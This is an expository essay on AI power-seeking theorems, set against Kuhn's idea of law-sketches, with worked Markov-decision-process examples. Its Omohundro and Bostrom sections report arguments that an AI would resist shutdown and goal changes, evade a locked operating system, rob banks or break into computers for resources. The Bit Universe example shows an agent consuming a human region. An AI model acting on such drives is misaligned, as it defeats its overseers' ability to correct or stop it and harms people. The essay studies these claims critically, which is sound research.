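# Power-seeking theorems as law-sketches, and how far they have been specialized

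## Law-sketches, specialization and Markov decision processes

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, under stated conditions, most goals an agent could have lead it to keep its options open, avoid shutdown or gain power. They come from AI safety research and formalize an older verbal claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of how optimal agents tend to behave across many goals. Later work has extended the result to suboptimal agents, including those produced by training.

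The power-seeking theorems concern abstract states, actions and rewards. To apply one to a real system, someone must first decide what the system's states and actions are, and then show that the theorem's conditions hold there. How often has anyone done this, and with what results? Physicists face a similar task when they apply a general formula to a specific problem, and philosophers of science have terms for how they do it.

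### f = ma as a law-sketch

The vocabulary comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In a postscript of 1969 to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn gave the name "symbolic generalizations" to formulas such as f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) that the members of a scientific community use without argument. Such formulas give the group a place to attach logic and mathematics. But physicists, Kuhn added, do not quite apply their mathematics to f = ma itself. The formula is "a law-sketch or a law-schema", and it takes a new form with each new problem:

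| Problem | Version of f = ma | What the physicist supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall | mg = m d²s/dt² | Weight is the only force; s is the distance fallen |
| Simple pendulum | mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt² | Only the part of the weight along the arc counts; an angle θ and a length l replace the distance |
| Two coupled oscillators | m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d), and a second equation | Springs of stiffness k₁ and k₂ pull on the first body, and one formula becomes two |

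To get from f = ma to the second line of the table, someone has to look at a pendulum and decide which forces act on the bob and in what direction; swapping symbols is not enough. Kuhn's *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974) uses this to argue that empirical content enters a theory at the top, when the physicist writes down the version to calculate with, as well as at the bottom, when the final predictions are compared with meter readings. Philosophers at the time commonly thought that it entered only at the bottom and that the theory itself was pure mathematics. f = ma also can't be shorthand for a long list of its versions, because physicists would still need some way to tell which version goes with which problem, and they often agree on the right version for a problem that none of them has seen before.

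Students learn to specialize a law-sketch by seeing a new problem as like one they have already solved. Physics students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. Their difficulty is nearly always in setting up the equation, and once they see the likeness, only the algebra remains. Kuhn found the same pattern in the history of mechanics. Galileo worked out that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see the ball as a kind of pendulum with its weight at a single point. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a bundle of such point pendulums whose bonds could be released in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli saw water running out of a tank in the same way and used this to find the speed of the jet. A single law covers all three problems, stated at the time as "actual descent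 equals potential ascent", but a reader who understood those words without knowing the problems could have done almost nothing with the law.

Several sets of rules can fit everything physicists have done so far and still disagree about the next case. So although Kuhn grants that a philosopher could probably write down rules that reconstruct past work, this would not settle which rules, if any, students had picked up without noticing. Suppose one rule defines electrical resistance as voltage divided by current, and another defines it as the reading on a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument that measures resistance. The two agree until somebody raises the voltage and finds the ratio drifting. By the bridge rule, Ohm's law (I = V/R) fails at high voltage. By the other rule, Ohm's law cannot fail, so the experimenter has discovered that resistance changes.

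As Kuhn admits, this does not prove that no adequate set of rules exists. Andersen, Barker and Chen (1996), in *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology*, look for support in experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others, in which people reliably graded the instances of a concept as better or worse examples of it. If people sorted things by strict definition, every instance ought to count equally. This evidence is indirect, because most of it concerns concepts such as colors, furniture and birds, and because people also grade number concepts, which do have strict definitions. The part of Kuhn's account that matters for power-seeking theorems is that a general formula is of little use to a community that has no stock of problems solved with it, and this does not depend on the psychology.

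### Guiding principles and special laws

Kuhn never spelled out how a sketch is related to its versions. Philosophers of the structuralist school, who reconstruct scientific theories as nets of more and less general laws, have worked on the relation since the late 1970s. Díez and Moulines (2022), in *Guiding Principles and Special Laws*, put Newton's second law at the top of such a net and call it a guiding principle. Roughly stated, the principle is that for any motion that might count as mechanical, there are some forces whose sum equals the body's mass times its acceleration. It doesn't specify the forces, so no observed motion can refute the principle taken alone. Guided by it, physicists search for the forces, and they find the special laws, such as those for springs or gravity.

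Lorenzano and Díaz (2020), in *Laws, Models, and Theories in Biology*, give the clearest account of the step from a general law to a more specific one, which structuralists call specialization. The general law leaves certain dependencies open (force depends on something, in some way), and the special law fills them in. The special law can't be deduced from the general one alone, just as the law of a spring can't be derived from f = ma alone. Specialization can go through several stages, each narrower than the last. When no dependencies remain open, the result is a hypothesis about a particular kind of system, and experiments can refute it.

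The consequences of a failure depend on the case. Physicists long hoped to explain light with Newton's mechanics. Reflection and refraction more or less fitted, but diffraction did not, and they eventually concluded that light was not a mechanical phenomenon. This narrowed the scope of mechanics but left the rest of the theory unchanged. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, but nobody could exclude Mercury from mechanics while keeping the other planets, so its orbit remained an anomaly until general relativity explained it.

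Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that the theory of natural selection amounts to the banal truth that if a kind of creature flourishes somewhere, something about the creature or the place must be the reason. Díez and Moulines reply that this accurately describes the theory's guiding principle but not the theory itself. For example, if moths near Sheffield escape predators by camouflage, wing color passes to offspring with random variation, and soot darkened the tree trunks in the 1960s, then the moths there should turn from white to dark. That claim could have been false. So a general statement that looks empty can still be useful if someone has specified the details for particular cases.

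There are limits, however, on how a law-sketch can be filled in. Díez and Moulines note that if any force law were allowed, however contrived, one could even give a mechanical account of diffraction. Physicists accept a special law only if it is similar enough to the ones they already have, and there is no general rule for how similar it must be.

### What changes when the sketch is a theorem

Like f = ma, a power-seeking theorem has blanks. It holds for any environment of a certain kind, and the user has to supply the environment. But a law-sketch is an empirical claim that still needs content, whereas a power-seeking theorem is a proven conditional: if the environment has a certain structure, then most goals favor a certain action. Experiments can neither refute nor confirm this conditional.

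Once someone has shown that the conditions hold in a given model, the conclusion follows by deduction, which is what the structuralists deny of special laws. The work lies instead in establishing whether the conditions do hold in the model, and whether the model fairly represents the system that people care about. If the conditions fail, the theorem implies nothing about the case either way. A physicist whose spring law fails can try another force, and a theorist whose environment lacks the required structure can prove a different theorem or redraw the environment. Redrawing the environment invites the same abuse as a contrived force law, because with enough freedom in drawing the model, almost any system can be made to satisfy the conditions.

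Specializing a theorem means filling in its blanks for a named case and checking that its conditions hold there. Actual uses of the theorems fall into four grades, ranging from much less than this to somewhat more.

1. Cited only. An author mentions the theorem in support of a general claim and names no case. Kuhn's remark about physics applies here too: an observer who learns that a group accepts f = ma without question has not yet learned how the group connects it to anything.
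2. Applied by informal argument. The author names a case and argues in words that the theorem bears on it. Turner and colleagues do this when they imagine a robot crossing a room with a vase in it and write that one of their propositions "suggests" that optimal behavior tends to avoid breaking the vase at once, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. They do not write down the room's states.
3. Applied with conditions checked. The author writes the case down as a formal model and verifies each condition. The same paper does this for a small made-up environment with a fork between left and right, going through the proposition's requirements one at a time.
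4. Prediction tested by experiment. The author derives a prediction about some system and then observes the system. A failed prediction would count against the model of the system and leave the theorem as it was.

Only the third and fourth grades involve a specialization in the full sense. The grades measure how much work an author has done, so an informal argument may still reach a true conclusion.

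### Markov decision processes

Most of the theorems assume a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as an exchange of three signals. The environment presents a state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Transition probabilities specify how likely each new state is, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that the present state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

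A cleaning robot with five states illustrates the remaining terms. At the start it has two actions. It can press its own off switch, which takes it to the state Off, or it can roll into the hallway. From the hallway it can go to the kitchen or the study, where it then stays. Every transition has probability 1. Off is a terminal state, meaning one that the agent cannot leave, and researchers often use such states to represent shutdown.

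A reward function assigns a number to each state. Here the start and the hallway are worth 0, Off 0.6, the kitchen 1 and the study 0.2, and the robot collects a state's number at every time step it spends there. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The robot has two choices at the start and two in the hallway, so it has four policies. Under two of them, the robot presses the switch immediately and never reaches the hallway, so they differ only in what it would do there.

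Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that go on forever. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes the sum finite as long as γ is below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, switching off earns 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 0.6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 5.4. The rooms are one step further away, so their sums begin at γ².

| Course of action | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.5 |
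|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Hallway, then kitchen | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Hallway, then study | 1.62 | 0.1 |

An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted reward for a given reward function. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy goes to the kitchen. At γ = 0.5 the extra step discounts the kitchen's reward too heavily, and the optimal policy is to switch off. The optimal policy also depends on the reward function. If the rewards for Off and the kitchen are swapped, then at γ = 0.9 switching off earns 9 and going to the kitchen earns 4.86. In general, if the start and the hallway give zero reward, switching off is optimal exactly when the reward for Off is at least γ times the larger of the two room rewards. This is a very small conditional theorem. It holds for every robot that this MDP describes, but it does not help identify which robots those are.

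Whether a theorem about terminal states has any bearing on switching off a real machine depends on how someone chose the model's states and actions before doing any mathematics. Those choices take judgment, as they do for the pendulum, and Sutton and Barto write that making them is at present "more art than science". In their example of a can-collecting robot, a robot that runs its battery flat while searching must shut down and wait for someone to rescue it. Their MDP gives the robot a reward of −3 and returns it to the state of high charge, so the model has no terminal state. In the cleaning robot's MDP, the kitchen and the study are terminal states as well as Off, because the robot never leaves them. Only the label identifies Off as the state in which the machine is switched off.

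Turner and colleagues also leave the reward function blank. Their basic object, a "rewardless MDP", has only states, actions and transition probabilities, and its discount rate is left variable. For the cleaning robot, this would keep the map of the house but remove the rewards. Their theorems then concern how many of the ways of filling in the rewards make the hallway a better choice than the off switch.

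## 2008 to 2016: drives stated in words and a first formal model

Turner and colleagues formalized a claim that had existed in words for about a decade. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The qualification makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone shown a system without a drive can suppose that something in its design counteracts it. Like a guiding principle in physics, the claim has to be made more specific before evidence can refute it.

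### Omohundro's drives

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute version of the argument, Omohundro (2009) uses the example of a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. The robot may run on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, as long as it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

The first drive is toward self-improvement. A better search algorithm would improve all the robot's later games, so the robot has a strong reason to look for one. A bad change would do equally lasting damage, so the robot also has a reason to study its own workings first. Omohundro doubts that barriers would prevent self-improvement. If changing itself serves its goal, the robot would try to get around a locked operating system, and a robot with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code could build a second machine to run the better version.

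The next drive, toward rationality, supports most of the others. Omohundro's argument for it relies on the expected utility theorem from economics. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the outcomes are. As Omohundro states the theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function, or it can lose resources for nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but a machine that examines its own design can look for all of them. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to approach the ideal of the rational economic agent.

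Such an agent has a reason to protect its utility function, since a chess robot that someone alters to prefer checkers will win less chess. Omohundro allows exceptions when the utility function refers to its own stored contents, when it takes up too much memory, and when visibly adopting a taste for revenge would deter an attacker. The agent should also guard the way it measures success. An agent whose goal is to maximize an internal counter of games won can raise the counter directly, but doing so achieves nothing if the goal is to win actual games.

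Self-protection follows because a robot can't win games once someone has switched it off. The last drive is to acquire resources and use them efficiently, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restates and regroups the drives as self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. In that paper, the chess robot has reason to rob banks for money to buy chess books and tutors, and to break into computers for the computing power its algorithms need.

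The weak point is the step from the expected utility theorem to a prediction about what machines will become. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, point out that an agent can be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice. People buy extended warranties, but they rarely fall for the same blatant trick repeatedly. An agent that is not yet a maximizer might also judge it too dangerous to become one, because a maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function omits, and the agent may not know how to write down everything it values. Any sequence of decisions also maximizes some utility function, however contrived, so calling a system a maximizer predicts nothing without a restriction on which utility functions it could have.

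Armstrong and colleagues conclude that AI systems almost certainly could develop the drives, but that showing they very likely would requires further assumptions. They also come close to treating Omohundro's agent as a law-sketch when they suggest using it as economists use supply and demand curves, as a simplified case that helps designers explain departures from it.

### Bostrom's thesis and its two halves

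In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the claim the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it more carefully. Certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

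Bostrom qualifies most of his five instrumental goals. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence, and if rivals have already taken the accessible resources, a latecomer may have nothing to gain by expanding. His strongest case is an agent without serious rivals that can settle space with little effort by using self-replicating probes. Even if it only wanted to make 32 paperclips, it might keep acquiring resources to repeatedly check that it had made them properly, as long as doing so had no downside.

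*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) separates two claims that the thesis joins with the word "implying". *Goal Realization* holds that certain means would help to achieve many goals in many situations. *Goal Pursuit* holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe needs a claim even stronger than *Goal Pursuit*.

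A defender of the thesis could count those scruples as part of the agent's goal. The agent then does pursue whatever best serves its goal, so Goal Pursuit holds, but Goal Realization is now in doubt because it is no longer clear that robbing a bank serves that goal.

### What the verbal thesis leaves blank

A theorem about instrumental convergence has to specify at least four things that Bostrom's wording leaves open.

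- **The goals.** More resources are of little use to an agent whose goal is to do nothing. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, add that the goals that matter are those that future systems will actually have. Human intentions and training will constrain these, so they may not be typical of goals in general.
- **Their weights.** There are infinitely many possible goals, and "a wide range" of them could still be a tiny share. To say that most goals favor some action, one needs a probability distribution over goals or another way of comparing them.
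- **The situations.** Bostrom's qualifications about rivals, costs and expert advice show how much depends on the environment.
- **The way agents decide.** Omohundro's argument is about agents that approximately maximize expected utility. Bales and colleagues note that the thesis also assumes that AI systems will have goals at all, which some researchers dispute.

### A universe divided into regions

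*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was one of the earliest attempts to put the argument into mathematics. Its model universe consists of n regions, with region i in some state sᵢ. The agent starts with a set of resources, which may be energy, matter or even a technique. Each time step runs as follows.

1. The agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions. Region i receives the share Rᵢ.
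2. The share determines which actions are available there. An action called HALT requires no resources, so the agent always has at least one option.
3. The agent picks an action aᵢ in each region. The action and the present state together determine the region's next state.
4. The region returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than Rᵢ. The agent adds these to whatever it did not allocate and begins the next step.

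The agent stops acting in every region after finitely many steps. Its utility depends only on the final state and is the sum of a separate utility for each region: U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). The agent knows all the rules and picks a strategy with the highest possible total utility. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region.

An action is *null* if it yields no new resources, meaning that everything the region returns was already in Rᵢ. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that never uses up the resources put into it and includes at least one non-null action. Building solar panels is an example, since it takes energy at first and later returns it. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that requires no resources to start with.

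Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about when the agent takes resources from region i:

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources left over from some optimal strategy. Then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. The agent can add the lunch to its plan and lose nothing.
- **Theorem 2.** Let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i supplies the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then *every* optimal strategy of an indifferent agent includes a non-null action in region i. Any strategy without one scores at most u elsewhere, and region i contributes the same amount either way.
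- **Theorem 3.** If the agent does care about region i, and its utility there can vary by at most Δ, the same conclusion holds when the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δ.

The proofs take a few lines each, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious to find the theorems trivial.

### A worked example with two regions

To illustrate the model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares invented a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, uses one unit. The agent's utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

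This example has two regions with three bits each. The human region starts as 1, 0, 1 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. The workshop region starts as 0, 0, 0 and has weight 1. The agent starts with no energy.

| Bits burned in the human region | Best use of the workshop | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn one bit and flip another; the third stays 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Burn one bit and flip the other two | 2 |
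| 2 | Flip two bits; the third stays 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Flip all three bits | 3 |

Without energy from the human region, the agent scores at most 1, so u = 1. Burning is a free lunch, and burning three bits gives the agent enough energy for a plan that scores 3. The conditions of Theorem 2 hold, so every optimal strategy takes energy from the human region. The only way to score 3 is to burn the entire region.

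Now suppose that each 1 in the human region is worth w. Utility there can vary by 3w, so Theorem 3 applies when 3 > 1 + 3w, that is, when w is below 2/3. Working through the options directly shows that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary:

| Value of w | Optimal treatment of the human region | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Burn all three bits | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Burn only the 0 | 2 + 2w |
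| Above 1 | Burn nothing, and flip the 0 to a 1 | 1 + 3w |

The agent changes the human region in all three cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion about the Bit Universe in general, and add that people living in such a region would be unlikely to want what the agent turns it into.

The result depends on the starting point. If the workshop begins as 1, 1, 1 and w is 0, extra energy is useless and Theorem 2 does not apply. Theorem 1 still applies, so an optimal strategy can either burn human bits or halt immediately.

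### What the model could be specialized to

The model fills the last of the four blanks completely, since its agent is a perfect maximizer. It restricts goals to sums over regions and lets the user specify the situation. It does not weight goals. Theorem 2 applies to one utility function at a time, and whether its conditions hold depends on that function, so it does not show that *most* goals favor taking resources. Turner and colleagues later addressed this gap, partly with POWER, a measure that averages over many reward functions.

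The conclusion of Theorem 2 is also weaker than it may sound, because it guarantees only a non-null action, which could be as small as picking one apple in an orchard. The agent strips a whole region because of the rules of the Bit Universe, where burning uses no resources and nobody resists.

The best candidates for a specialization are systems with clear internal boundaries, which might include a program that schedules jobs on a shared computer. The regions would be the users' disks, and free storage would be a resource. Suppose the program's objective counted only finished jobs, it could delete idle files without penalty, and the extra space would allow one more job to finish. Then every optimal schedule would take space from somebody's disk. To check this for a real scheduler, someone would need to read its objective and permissions and show that it comes close to finding the best schedule.

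The model handles self-preservation poorly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent stands outside its environment, so its death has to be added as a special rule, for example that the agent loses all effective actions once a certain region is in a certain state. They also note that real physics has no sharp boundaries between regions, and that the model does not show when an agent with limited computing power would begin to behave as the model predicts.

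They nevertheless apply it to the Earth. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an indifferent agent would take the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, unless taking them used more resources than it gained. They consider such a loss implausible, since each square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. They reply to the suggestion that cooperation is itself a convergent goal by saying that their agent trades only while trade yields more than force. They make these arguments informally, without writing down states or actions for the biosphere or estimating the resources needed to harvest it.

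The Bit Universe specializes the model to an invented case with checkable conditions. Nobody appears to have specialized the model to an existing AI system or tested a prediction from it. Thorstad calls the model the Regional Allocation Model and assesses it as an argument about existential risk. *Toy model*, an online post that illustrates some of Omohundro's drives, uses a separate setup in which one agent's goal is to have exactly one box on a marked square and another earns a reward for every box pushed there.

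## 2019 to 2021: theorems about optimal policies

A theorem showing that most goals favor gaining power has to hold the environment fixed and compare many reward functions in it. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) was the first attempt. It covered environments without randomness and assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner soon found that one of its main results supported less than it had seemed to. The version that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, allows random transitions and any distribution of rewards. It uses a new central argument based on swapping states.

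### Options as visit distributions

In the 2021 theory, an agent's options are the different ways it could spend its time. For a given starting state, policy and discount rate γ, a state visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit t steps from now counted as γᵗ of a visit.

For the cleaning robot at γ = 0.9, switching off immediately gives one visit to the start and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to Off. Going to the kitchen gives 1 for the start, 0.9 for the hallway and 8.1 for the kitchen. The visits total 10 in both cases, and 1/(1 − γ) in general. A policy's total reward is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. With a reward of 0.6 for Off, switching off earns 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, as before. The set of visit distributions depends only on the environment, so it is the same for every reward function.

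A visit distribution is *non-dominated* if it is strictly better than all the others for at least one reward function. Dominated distributions are redundant. For example, if a robot can stay in either of two rooms, alternating between them is dominated, because staying in the better room always earns at least as much.

### An environment with eight states

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small environment that has no randomness. The state names here are plain-language versions of their symbols.

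| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Terminal, left entrance or right entrance |
| Terminal | Nowhere else |
| Left entrance | Upper left or lower left |
| Upper left | Lower left |
| Lower left | Lower left again, or upper left |
| Right entrance | Upper right or lower right |
| Upper right | Upper right again, or lower right |
| Lower right | Lower right again, or upper right |

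The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay in the upper right state but not in the upper left one. From the start it has 11 visit distributions, of which one goes through the terminal state, four go left and six go right. The five non-dominated ones are staying in the terminal state, staying in the lower left, alternating on the left beginning with the upper left, and staying in either of the two states on the right.

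The *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that some optimal policy takes it, for a reward function drawn at random from a given distribution. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and γ is very close to 1. Integrating gives a probability of about 0.47 for going right, 0.29 for going left and 0.24 for the terminal state. Going right is the most likely to be optimal, but it is optimal for less than half of reward functions.

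### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well an optimal agent would do on average. Let D be a distribution over reward functions with bounded rewards, and let V*(s, γ) be the highest expected discounted reward available from state s under a reward function R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × (average of V*(s, γ) − average of R(s)),

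where both averages are over D. The formula subtracts the reward of s itself because the agent is already there and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the rest, so that POWER always lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards. Turner and colleagues define POWER at γ = 0 and γ = 1 by taking limits.

The lower left state requires the most calculation. Let x be its reward and y the upper left state's reward. After rescaling, staying put is worth x, and alternating is worth (γx + y)/(1 + γ). Alternating is better exactly when y is larger than x, so the better option is worth (γx + max(x, y))/(1 + γ). With uniform rewards, x averages 1/2 and max(x, y) averages 2/3, which gives the middle row of this table.

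| State | Choices | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | None | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | Stay, or visit the upper left and come back | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Lower right | Stay, or move to the upper right and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The POWER of the lower left state depends on the discount rate γ. As γ approaches 0, it rises to 2/3, the same as that of the lower right state. An agent that cares only about the next step has two states to choose from in both places, so it doesn't matter that it can't remain in one of them. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the lower left state falls to 7/12.

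A state that leads to more options can have less POWER if those options come later. In an example from Turner's first version, one state offers an immediate choice between two permanent states, and another offers a choice among three after a one-step wait. With uniformly distributed rewards, the second state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

A patient agent's POWER hardly changes when it makes a move it can undo. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Large changes in a patient agent's POWER can therefore come only from moves that are hard to reverse, such as entering a terminal state.

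An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, also tries to quantify an agent's control over its future. In an environment without randomness, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and that the measure can score two states equally even when one offers more control over the whole path. They acknowledge a related weakness in POWER, which assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. It would be odd to say that a person who can buy any lottery ticket has the power to win just because some policy picks the winning one.

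Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has an astronomically large number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. A second state leads to three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. With uniform rewards, the second state has more POWER, although an agent that learns by trial and error would practically never find the two rare actions and would have more real choice in the first. For such cases, they define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows, but their main theorems do not use it.

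### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Probabilities such as 0.47 depend on the distribution of rewards, and nobody knows the right distribution over the goals of future systems. The 2021 theorems don't require one. They concern the *orbit* of any given reward function, which is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its values among the states. If all eight states have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members.

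A claim holds for *most* reward functions, in the sense Turner and colleagues use, if in every orbit at least as many members favor the first option as favor the second. Ties count for neither side. Two small orbits in the eight-state environment show what this allows, for any γ strictly between 0 and 1:

| Rewards | Right optimal, left not | Left optimal, right not | Neither favored |
|---|---|---|---|
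| One state has 1, the other seven have 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One state has 0, the other seven have 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the first orbit, the sides are tied because each has three states where the single reward could be. In the second, the agent can avoid a bad upper right or lower right state by staying in the other one. It can also avoid a bad upper left state by staying in the lower left, but it can't permanently avoid a bad lower left state without giving up the left side. This explains the difference between 2 and 1.

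"Most" is weaker than it sounds, because an orbit that splits evenly satisfies the definition. Each theorem therefore has a second part that gives a condition under which the reverse claim fails, so that not every orbit can be tied. The claims also hold only for pairs. If most reward functions favor A over B and most favor B over C, it does not follow that most rank all three in the order A, B, C.

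The definition extends from single reward functions to distributions over them. Rearranging a distribution changes which state gets which distribution of rewards. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, rearranging changes nothing and the orbit has one member, so a "most" claim becomes an ordinary inequality between probabilities. The theorems also cover individual reward functions, because a distribution can put all its weight on one.

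Counting the members of an orbit gives each one equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others, and that the theorems do not account for this.

### Why a swap is enough

The proof needs only one permutation of the eight states. It swaps the left and right entrances, the upper left and upper right, and the lower left and lower right, and it leaves the start and terminal states fixed. This permutation turns each of the four visit distributions on the left into one of the six on the right, so Turner and colleagues say that the right-hand set *contains a copy* of the left-hand set. The converse fails because nothing on the left corresponds to staying in the upper right.

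Now take a reward function R for which going left is strictly better than going right, and let R′ be the same function after the swap. Write Left(R) for the best total reward available by going left under R, and similarly for the other cases. Then

Left(R′) ≤ Right(R) < Left(R) ≤ Right(R′).

1. Under R′, each option on the left earns exactly what its copy on the right earned under R. The best option on the left therefore can't earn more than the best option on the right did, which gives Left(R′) ≤ Right(R).
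2. The middle inequality is the assumption that R strictly favors going left.
3. Under R′, the copy of the best option on the left earns what the original earned under R. The copy is available on the right, possibly along with something better, so Left(R) ≤ Right(R′).

So R′ strictly favors going right. R′ is in the same orbit as R because it is a rearrangement of R, and the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each orbit member that favors going left therefore has its own partner that favors going right, so in every orbit at least as many reward functions favor going right as favor going left.

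For going right to be optimal, it must also do at least as well as the terminal state. The swap doesn't change the terminal state's reward, so if going left did at least as well as the terminal state under R, going right does at least as well under R′. Without this property the argument would fail, because a swap that favored going right might favor some other option even more. Several of the theorems' conditions rule this out.

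### Results for every discount rate

By Proposition 6.6, state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for most bounded reward distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1, if the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′. If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse claim fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The lower right state meets both conditions when compared with the lower left.

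Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in the same state s. It assumes that the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. It has two conclusions, each with its own further condition.

- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most bounded reward distributions.
- If the agent, starting from s, can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most reward distributions of any kind.

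Both conclusions hold for every γ from 0 to 1. When 0 < γ < 1, they become strict if action a offers an extra option that is non-dominated among all the agent's options at state s. In the eight-state environment, going right meets every condition when compared with going left, and the extra option is to go directly to the upper right and stay there.

The difficulty is that a copy of a visit distribution has to match both how often the agent visits each state and, through the discounting, how soon. An extra corridor on one side would delay every visit beyond it, so the distributions would no longer match even if the rooms at the end were identical.

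The cleaning robot example fails for this reason. The robot reaches Off in one step but needs two to reach the kitchen or the study, so neither room can serve as a copy of Off. The conclusion itself is false for some orbits, so a better proof would not help. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and the robot's five states have the rewards 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 1 in some order. Switching off then earns the reward of Off, and going to the hallway earns the average of the hallway's reward and the better room's reward. Of the 120 possible orders, 70 make switching off optimal and 50 make the hallway optimal. Most of these rewards are close to the maximum, so avoiding bad states matters most, and the longer route passes through one more state that could be bad.

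Turner and colleagues say the symmetries needed for Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 are hard to satisfy. Real environments rarely have two branches whose timing matches step for step.

### Results for average reward

The problem disappears if the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). That average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, not on the route it takes. Turner and colleagues use the established term for these long-run shares, *recurrent state distributions*. The simplest is a 1-cycle, in which the agent stays in one state forever.

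The 11 visit distributions in the eight-state environment reduce to six long-run patterns: staying in the terminal state, staying in the lower left, alternating on the left, staying in the upper right, staying in the lower right, and alternating on the right. Going to the lower left directly and going there through the upper left now count as the same option.

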